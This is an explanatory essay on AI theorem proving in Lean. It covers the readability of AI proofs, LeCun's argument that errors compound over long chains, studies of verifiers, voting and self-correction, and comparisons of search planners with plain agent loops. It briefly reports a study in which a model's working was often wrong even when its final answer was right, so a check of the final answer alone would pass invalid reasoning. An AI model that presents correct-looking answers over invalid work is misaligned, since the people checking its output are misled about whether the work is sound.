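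Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, found one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's results. The Partition Principle states that if you divide a set into pieces, there are never more pieces than elements. This follows easily from the Axiom of Choice, which lets you pick one element from each piece. For over a century, nobody knew whether the Partition Principle also implies the Axiom of Choice. According to OpenAI's paper, it does not. Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky to whoever solved the problem, but in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026) he refuses to send one.

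After more than 15 years on such questions, he can usually skim a paper in his field and work out the strategy, but he couldn't with this one. He found the terminology slightly off and some of the lemmas strange, and several of the references were unpublished lecture notes. He thinks a journal should reject such a paper without review, because making a proof readable is the author's job. He didn't look at the Lean code, which was enormous and in a language he barely uses. His complaint is therefore about communication and gives no reason to doubt the result.

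The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows an example from the writer David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture one that crosses it three times. By failing, they come to see why the claim is true. Lean automates the sceptic's part in this exercise, so someone who reads only the certificate never goes through it.

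But mathematicians already take most published theorems on authority, since nobody has time to check everything they cite. Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check.

Some defenders might argue that an unreadable Lean proof meets David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, answers that he knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article written strictly that way.

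In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists initiated a declaration that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Bastounis and colleagues quote it and make the same point about the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. They say people cared about the hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to contain ideas useful elsewhere. After OpenAI's announcement about fluids, the Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were weak at understanding why people work on a problem.

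How much this matters depends on what a proof is for. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability in support of science, and a sound certificate for a faithful statement provides both. An engineer who needs a bound, or a mathematician deciding whether to give up on a conjecture, can use a theorem without understanding its proof. But understanding also helps with reliability. People who work with a definition tend to notice when it is wrong, so an error in the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem could last for years if nobody uses them.

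A proof that is hard to read today may become easier to read later. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests looking for an equivalent proof that is shorter when written using a shared library of concepts. An AI that never introduces a definition may repeat the same argument many times, and factoring out the repetition would make the proof shorter and probably clearer. Letovsky has a doctorate in AI but says he is not a mathematician, and a short proof can still be baffling. But mathematicians already simplify one another's proofs, and they have begun to simplify those written by AI. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that Will Sawin received an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture on a Friday night and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving it.

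Readers are harder to find for 722 papers than for the one famous result Sawin had to think about. In mid-November an entry in Karagila's *Blog posts from 2026* reported that most people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers. AI could do some of the rewriting. An assessment that theHigherGeometer quoted in October mentions someone who asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the papers and got it. The assessment's author wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

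## Do errors multiply over a long chain of reasoning?

A single wrong step can sink a proof, and a long proof gives an unreliable proposer many chances to make one. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, used this to argue that today's language models are "doomed". He made the case at a New York University debate in March 2023 and summarised it on Twitter, in a thread that the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. If each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

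$$(1-e)^n$$

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. LeCun argued that training can reduce the error rate per step but can't eliminate the problem. He proposed replacing such models with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which he presented at a seminar covered in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

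Tokens are an awkward unit for this argument because most of them are easy. A model that writes a correct 1,000-token proof half the time has an error rate *e* of only 0.07% per token. Most of the studies below therefore count larger steps, such as a move in a puzzle, or measure a task by how long it takes a person.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, that nothing corrects them and that every step is essential. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, rightly accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems, especially those with a verifier, make independent errors that they can't recover from.

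### Errors that cluster

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. But probabilities multiply even without independence. The chance of getting two steps right is always the chance of getting the first right times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right. Assuming independence lets us use the same average error rate at every step.

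Predicting success on a long chain from the average error rate per step can be badly misleading. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of all problems and gets 2% of steps wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step problems, compared with the 37% expected if every step had a 1% chance of error. At 1,000 steps it still completes about half, because nearly all its failures are on the problems where it makes mistakes at all.

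### Does the error rate stay constant?

Early experiments seemed to support LeCun. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones.

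They then compared the models' written working with the correct calculation, value by value. Some values were wrong because the model made a mistake at that step, but usually more were wrong because it applied the right operation to an earlier wrong number. Errors spread the same way in LeCun's argument, although these models are now more than three years old.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a list that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in over half of its runs when it answered without thinking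 first.

The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones the researchers had chosen. When those answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. It makes a model less likely to recover from its first mistake, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, which has no earlier mistakes to influence the model.

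Training models to think before they answer removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained only wrong answers or only correct ones. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why.

Sinha and colleagues also turn LeCun's formula into an argument for optimism. A model with error rate *e* reaches a success rate *s* at a length of

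$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success from 69 to 693. In a version of the task with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 numbers.

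A constant error rate per step is often a decent approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted three kinds of curve to data from 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, the shape in LeCun's formula, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, so good results on short tasks would not have predicted the failure.

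### The half-life of an AI agent

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task takes a person fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. If the chance is constant, the time horizon is a half-life, so a model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long as its time horizon.

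A constant failure rate didn't fit the data perfectly. It implies that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. People did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was over 20%.

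Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after a new analysis of the same data. It used the survival curve

$$S(t)=\exp\!\left(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where *t* is the length of the task, λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is smaller. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

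But the data may not support that reading. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve, as long as the rate differs between tasks. Most successes on long tasks then come from the easier of those tasks, as in the example with two kinds of problem. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao's way of telling the explanations apart is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If every task has its own constant rate, a model should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks exactly as often as it succeeds once at two-hour tasks, since both involve two hours' worth of risk. Double successes will be rarer than that if the rate falls during a task, and more common if it rises. (This assumes, among other things, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour.)

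Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. The newer release was less clear. Three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison showed a rising rate, but none of ten did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. Even a clear rise would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound within a task, or a task's difficulty for a model might grow faster than the time it takes a person.

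Whatever the exact shape of the curve, the error rate has fallen quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the error rate is constant within each task, the chance of failure per human-minute would have fallen from 1.2% to 0.04%. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. Progress also seems slower where nobody can check answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

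A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and nobody knows how short a task has to be before the same model is 99% reliable. A constant failure rate implies about 23 minutes. The curve that Ord now slightly prefers implies less than a minute and a half if κ is still 0.6, and METR's usual curve implies roughly 20 times as long as that. The 99% horizon matters more for proofs than the 50% horizon because one error is enough to spoil a proof.

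### Steps that don't matter

LeCun's last assumption is that every step is essential. Dziri and colleagues found an exception when a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers. In 82.3% of the cases where the final answer was correct, the working contained at least one error. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised answers. A test that checks only the final answer would give these responses full marks, even though the working would not be a valid proof.

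Research proofs give a better reason to relax the assumption, because most of the facts that Danus and Pharos accepted in the earlier examples never entered the final proofs. If each fact has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 0.7% chance that all 499 facts behind Danus's theorem are right, and a 96% chance that all four in Pharos's proof are.

### A sound check at every step

All of this concerns a proposer whose mistakes go unchecked. Now suppose a sound checker examines each step before the next one begins. If the step is wrong, the proposer tries again, up to *k* times. With independent tries, the chance that all of them fail is *e*^*k*, so the system completes *n* steps with probability

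$$(1-e^k)^n$$

A proposer that gets 30% of its steps wrong has about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁵ chance of writing 1,000 steps in a row correctly. If a verifier checks each step and the proposer gets up to ten tries, the chance of getting stuck is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, on a given step and about 0.6% over all 1,000 steps. Retrying adds little work, since a step takes 1.43 tries on average. If the system gets stuck, it returns no proof and can report the step where it failed.

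The required number of tries grows very slowly with the length of the proof. The same proposer needs only 16 tries per step to keep the chance of getting stuck at 0.6% over a million steps. It needs a few more if the checker sometimes rejects correct steps. If the checker rejects 10% of correct steps, ten tries per step leave a 4.7% chance of getting stuck in 1,000 steps, and 12 tries lower that to about 0.7%.

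An imperfect checker doesn't get rid of the exponential decay. Each accepted step is wrong with probability *u*, the undetected error rate derived earlier, so a chain of *n* accepted steps is entirely right with probability

$$(1-u)^n$$

This is LeCun's formula with a smaller error rate. The table shows the chance of a correct result for the same proposer, which gets 30% of its steps wrong. No checker in the table rejects a correct step. With an imperfect checker, the system keeps proposing steps until one passes.

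| Check on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵⁵ |
| Passes 5% of wrong steps | 81% | 12% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Passes 0.1% of wrong steps | 99.6% | 96% | 65% |
| Sound, up to ten tries | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

A checker that catches 95% of wrong steps helps a great deal over ten steps but is almost useless over 1,000. For a 90% chance that all 1,000 steps are correct, the checker could let through at most about one in every 4,100 wrong steps.

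The assumption that tries are independent remains a weak point, because retries don't help with a step that the model never gets right. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of these, the system gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, however many tries it has. When it gets stuck, it needs another route, which a planner or a better proposer could find. A sound checker also doesn't distinguish useful steps from valid ones that lead nowhere, so the table describes a proof whose route is already known.

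The longest AI proofs would be practically impossible without some way to correct errors. If Anthropic's system had written each of the 13 million lines of its Fermat proof with 99.9% accuracy and been unable to fix mistakes, its chance of success would have been about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰⁰.

### Voting instead of checking

Where there is no sound checker, a system can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

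Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns its move and the new position. It has no record of anything earlier, so a long history of mistakes can't build up. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong answer in competition with the right one, a lead of *m* votes picks the right answer at every one of *n* steps with probability

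$$\left(1+\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{m}\right)^{-n}$$

A lead of three votes is enough for a 95% chance of completing a million steps without error if *e* is 0.1%. The required lead rises to four if *e* is 1%, eight at 10% and 42 at 40%. It grows only with the logarithm of *n*, much like the number of tries with a sound checker. MAKER completed every move of the puzzle correctly, whereas a single pass with an error rate of one in 1,000 would succeed about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts.

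The votes weren't entirely independent, so MAKER discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Such answers tended to come from faulty reasoning, and those of more than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER refutes the claim that a language model must go wrong on a long enough task, but it doesn't solve the problem for proofs. The researchers supplied the strategy, and each move had exactly one right answer, which made the votes easy to count. A lemma has many correct proofs, which rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but that would bring back a learned checker.

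Voting also fails when the model is usually wrong. In the formula, no lead is large enough once *e* reaches 50%, and above 50%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. By contrast, a sound checker can work with a proposer that is right once in 1,000 tries. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally improved results on their running-total task, even when it used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. One reason may be that every vote came from a model with the same earlier mistakes in its context.

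### When the model corrects itself

LeCun's formula treats the first error as final. Fridman asked him in the interview whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth. Dziri and colleagues had already allowed for recovery in one of their proofs. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *c*. The chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps is then

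$$s_n=(1-e)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

which settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*) over a long chain. Without recovery it falls to zero. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* is much smaller than *e*, because a model in their tasks would recover only by stumbling on the right number. But if *e* is 1% and the model notices and repairs 9% of its outstanding errors at each step, it is right 90% of the time however long the chain is.

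A modest ability to repair mistakes would be enough to keep the chance of success from falling exponentially as the chain gets longer, and there is some evidence that models have this ability. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback.

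Telling a model to check itself is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recalculate the running total before each new addition. This helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen's thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing old answers from the context worked better. That is possible for a running total because only the latest value matters, but a proof may need a lemma from 100 pages earlier.

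To recover from an error in a proof, a model must also go back and rewrite the faulty step, because a proof that relies on a false lemma is invalid even if its conclusion is true. Even a 90% success rate, whatever the proof's length, is too low for a theorem that other people will build on. Self-correction is therefore most useful with a sound checker. In an agent loop with Lean, the model uses error messages to find where repairs are needed, and the final check keeps *u* at zero if the repairs fail.

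### Experiments that would settle the dispute

METR's curve won't show whether errors compound within a task, even with more points, because each task has only one length. Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points, running models repeatedly on each version, and deliberately inserting errors. The repeated runs would show how much tasks differ in difficulty. The inserted errors would measure *c* directly, and comparing early and late insertions would show whether recovery gets harder as the work goes on.

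Miranda's version of the test checks whether a statistical model with recoverable errors fits the results better than (1 − *e*)^*n*. Formal proofs would be a good place to try it. Researchers could break one lemma in a long Lean proof and give the proof to the same language model with and without Lean's error messages. If the language model usually found the broken lemma without the messages, LeCun's assumption that errors are never corrected would be wrong even for the language model alone. If it usually found the lemma only with the messages, the assumption would hold for the language model alone but not for the language model combined with Lean, which would strengthen the case for an outside checker.

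## Is an explicit search planner still needed?

Provers have traditionally avoided dead ends with a planner like AlphaProof's, which searches a tree of tactics using a trained value function. Others claim that a capable general-purpose model now does just as well in a simple agent loop, where it writes Lean code and revises it when Lean reports errors.

People who argue about whether an explicit search planner is still needed often mean different things by planning. It can mean choosing the next tactic, splitting a theorem into lemmas, or deciding which attempts get more compute. A system may need an explicit planner for one of these tasks but not for another.

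### Whole proofs, then revision

Models trained to write a whole proof in one go, such as Goedel-Prover-V2, came between tree search and agent loops. Lean checked only their finished text. According to the survey of earlier work in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), Seed-Prover added proof-specific structure around its own trained model, and its developers trained the next version, Seed-Prover 1.5, to use tools while proving.

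In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much revision helps on the 30 easier problems of Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-style problems stated in Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six problems with 128 independent proof attempts at each, and 11 with a single attempt followed by up to 20 rounds of revision using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, which is specialised for Lean, solved three with independent attempts and two with revision. So the plain revision loop depends on a model's ability to interpret error messages and change its approach, which the specialised prover mostly lacked.

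### Nine Erdős problems, with and without a planner

The best direct test comes from AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of it, each of which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit a Lean file.

- The *basic agent* is a plain loop. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model leaves notes as comments and a new session continues from there. Several copies run independently.
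- Another version adds AlphaProof as a tool. The model sends it a subgoal and gets back a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
- The evolutionary version adds a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks them seven at a time, and the software turns the rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players.
- The *full agent* has both AlphaProof and the pool.

To choose which unfinished proof to work on next, the full agent computes

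$$\text{score}=q+c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+v}$$

where *q* is the proof's rating scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *v* is the number of times the agent has already chosen it, *N* is the total number of choices so far and *c* is 0.2. This is close to the PUCT rule in HyperTree Proof Search, but it ranks whole unfinished proofs instead of tactics, and the values come from a language model's opinion.

The full agent did the large-scale runs, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per Erdős problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated those conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first terms of its sequence. The Erdős proofs cost a few hundred dollars per problem. That figure excludes the considerable expense of finding out which of the 353 problems were tractable.

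Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the other versions on the nine problems the full agent had solved. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent cost two to five times less on two of the harder ones, numbers 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the rest. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made no clear difference on four of the six problems reported in most detail and saved money on the other two. AlphaProof by itself solved none of the nine, even with about 64 hours of specialised processor time on each. The basic agent also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models.

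The nine problems were chosen because the full agent had solved them. This gave the full agent an advantage, which makes the basic agent's result more impressive, but it also leaves unknown how the basic agent would have done on the other 344. AlphaProof was also at a slight disadvantage, because it ran in a low-compute search mode without the training on variations of a problem that it used for the hardest olympiad problems.

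A run on problem 125 shows how the two kinds of system can work together. Let A be the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large N. The answer is no. AlphaProof proved some preliminary bounds but failed on the main lemma. Gemini, the general model, identified the lemma as too big and split it. One part was to find powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and another was to bound the gaps between sums at those scales. AlphaProof's tree search then found the tactics to prove the pieces, but it relied on Gemini for the choice of lemmas.

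### How far a plain loop can go

In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues at Meta extended the plain loop with their system h1. The paper's subtitle, "A Taste of the Bitter Lesson", refers to a 2019 essay in which Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform methods built around human expertise.

The model in h1 edits one Lean file for a limited number of turns, with tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of code. It then submits the file to a separate program that checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, another model call condenses the history into notes, and work continues from the current file. The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out. Among the successful runs, one needed 1,123 rounds of notes, and the longest took 95 hours.

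With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 past Putnam problems in PutnamBench, with one run per problem. On 100 formalized research problems with known solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, matched AlphaProof's score of 50 for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 of the 100. It also settled eight of 236 targets listed as open and showed that several statements were faulty by disproving them, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis.

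The most useful comparison is with AlphaProof Nexus, because both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the open Erdős problems, the results were:

| System | Success rate | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Nexus basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus full agent | 76% | $317 |

Including h1's failed runs raises its cost to $138. But the five problems leave out problem 125, one of the two on which the full agent saved money. All 16 of h1's attempts at it ended in Lean timeouts, and the cost measure is undefined without a success. A better connection to Lean might fix the timeouts without a planner, but until someone tries it, problem 125 counts in the full agent's favour.

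Moalla and colleagues report one other failure of this kind. Their loop didn't prove Burnside's theorem on groups of prime degree with Claude Opus 4.8, though it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. MerLean, which uses a more prescriptive workflow, proved it with the older Opus 4.7. Of 23 graduate-level theorems, including this one, MerLean proved ten at about $118 per success and h1 proved nine at about $44, both with Opus 4.7.

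A plain loop still needs careful design. AxProverBase, another simple loop, makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, compared with 69 for h1. Removing all of h1's search and inspection tools lowered its score on 100 PutnamBench problems from 69 to 49, but removing any single tool lowered it by at most four. The notes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the full PutnamBench from 554 to 598.

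h1's software doesn't impose a plan, but the model may well be making one. Its detailed prompt, which mostly explains the tools and discourages giving up, also advises the model to break a complex argument into lemmas and sketch the structure with `sorry`. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with this prompt beat six attempts with a one-line prompt, though nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from the advice about lemmas and sketches.

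### Choosing tactics

The case for a separate tactic planner is now weak. On its own, AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems, and *Reap* solved only two fewer of 195 problems with its value estimates switched off.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) appears to support tree search. It sampled five complete proofs for each of 244 competition problems in a test set called miniF2F. It then searched for proofs of the remaining theorems, keeping the correct opening steps of rejected proofs as nodes in a tree. One theorem states that a number over 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five samples failed at the step of showing that the cube root was less than 4. The system kept the five steps before it, gave the model Lean's error message, and got a different argument for that bound on the next try.

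The search raised the success rate from 71.7% to 86.9% with Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 61.1% to 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna. It also more than doubled the cost of the whole run, so this isn't an equal-cost comparison with sampling. But another method in the same test, which sampled 30 more proofs with written reflections on Lean's errors between rounds, solved fewer problems than VERITAS and cost two to three times as much as the tree search. Sampling without those reflections would probably have done even worse.

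Removing parts of the system shows what made the difference. The costs below are for the search alone.

| Version | Solved, Haiku | Cost | Solved, Luna | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples, no search | 175 | – | 149 | – |
| One round of search | 204 | $0.24 | 189 | $0.42 |
| Complete system | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |
| Without the tree | 210 | $0.86 | 204 | $1.50 |
| Without Lean's error messages | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |

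Without the search tree, the system solved two fewer problems with one model and two more with the other. Returning to Lean for more rounds mattered much more than the tree. The trees were tiny, averaging five nodes with Haiku and three with Luna, so the system was closer to an agent loop that can return to saved points than to AlphaProof. Saving those points reduced the cost by about 10%.

Tactic search is still useful as a tool inside a loop. In VERITAS, fixed combinations of Lean's automatic tactics completed 12 of the 37 extra proofs with Haiku and 25 of the 53 with Luna, often by replacing the one step that had failed. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs many candidate tactics at once and returns only the one that works. In one example, the model received about 30 tokens instead of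 the 30,000 the trials generated.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Every strong system discussed here uses lemmas on hard problems. People disagree about whether software should organise the lemmas or leave that to the model.

In EasyProver, the language model directs the search. An agent can hand a lemma or an alternative strategy to a child agent, then choose what to pursue next when the child returns a finished lemma, a counterexample or a partial finding. Each child starts with an empty context and its own copy of the project, and can create children of its own. The agents form a search tree, but EasyProver uses no value network or visit counts to guide it. The hardest proofs used over 300 agents. With Claude Fable 5 and no extra training, EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. But h1, which used other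 models and no child agents, proved 670 and all six. Both systems scored so close to full marks that these tests can't show whether delegation helped.

Kung and colleagues' system, LEAP, is stricter. It first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it drafts an informal plan and turns it into a Lean proof that may use `sorry` only in the new lemmas. Lean checks that the goal follows from those lemmas, which then become new goals in a graph. Branches that need the same lemma share it, so LEAP has to prove it only once.

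Lean can't check whether a split makes the problem easier, so a language model reviews each one. Kung and colleagues report that without this review, on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition, LEAP unfolded some definitions, folded them back, and ended up with a lemma identical to the theorem it had started with. Lean accepted the split because a theorem follows from itself. LEAP needed two runs to solve A5 with the reviewer, and failed in all eight runs without it.

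Sharing lemmas between branches also helped LEAP, which solved 25 of the 30 easier Lean-IMO-Bench problems and 17 of the 30 harder ones, compared with 22 and 12 when each branch could use only its own lemmas. Numina-Lean-Agent, a more flexible coding agent, solved only 13 of the easier problems and 7 of the harder ones when adapted to use the same Gemini model alone. Each system had two runs per problem, but one system's run may use far more compute than another's.

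Other results suggest otherwise. Goedel-Architect also arranges lemmas in a graph and assigns agents to prove them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems at about $1.47 each, using four attempts and informal proofs as a starting point. With the same model, h1 solved 598 at about $1.08 each. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model LEAP used, h1 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, including A5, at an average of $7.12 each. LEAP solved all nine Nexus Erdős problems, but so did the basic Nexus agent. There is little evidence that a capable model needs software to organise its lemmas on problems of this size.

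The evidence is better for whole research papers, where part of the difficulty is managing the project. A change to one definition can break proofs hundreds of lemmas away, and a mistranslated lemma can waste hours of later work. *LeanMarathon* keeps the plan in a single Lean file, which pairs each lemma's formal statement with a prose version of the statement and its proof. One agent drafts the file, and another checks the main theorems against the intended ones before any proving starts. Workers then prove in parallel any lemmas whose prerequisites are ready, each editing only its own part. A repair agent handles faults that affect several lemmas. An automatic check rejects any change that makes the dependencies in the prose differ from those in the code.

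In three runs on two papers, this system formalized all seven target theorems and proved 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan, since the two systems also use different models. But Moalla and colleagues accept that their loop works on a single file and that larger projects need some way to manage dependencies and share results. They would let the agents organise this among themselves. They note that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations involved about 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages over 88 hours.

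### Dividing the budget

Something has to decide when to continue, start again or give up, and the model does not always decide well. Claude Code, a general coding agent, solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems with Claude Opus 4.8, and 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave it their prompt and Lean tools. The same model solved 83 in h1. Part of the remaining gap arose because Claude Code could stop without calling the checker or after a rejection, whereas h1 made the model continue.

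Performance also depends on how a long run is divided. With Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems, h1 solved 50 when it condensed its history after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it waited for 200 turns. On the five Erdős problems, one long attempt reached an 82.5% success rate for $138, while three shorter attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate. But at larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one.

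A model can also predict which theorems are worth searching further. After the first five samples, VERITAS asks a language model, the Critic, to estimate the chance that further search will succeed. Theorems rated below 10% get two rounds instead of ten. Across Haiku and Luna, the system solved three of the 52 theorems with low ratings and 60 of the other 84. Without the Critic, the search cost 41% more with Haiku and found one extra proof, and it cost 26% more with Luna and found five.

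Nexus's pool of unfinished proofs is a more elaborate way to allocate effort, and the savings on problems 125 and 138 are the best evidence for it. The pool seems to help mainly by coordinating many workers. When a single worker used it, the system did worse than the basic agent, which continued from its own last attempt. Budget planning therefore has clearer support than a tactic planner, although it often only reduces the cost of a proof that the system could have found anyway.

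### A fair comparison

The question most worth testing at equal cost is whether software should organise the lemmas. The harder half of Lean-IMO-Bench would be a good first test, since LEAP solved 17 of its 30 problems and h1's published tests did not include it. Researchers could run h1 with the same Gemini model, then add LEAP's lemma graph and reviewer while keeping the Lean tools and time limits unchanged. A third version could drop the advice about lemmas from h1's prompt. Each version would get the same dollar budget per problem, which would also cover failed runs and calls to the reviewer.

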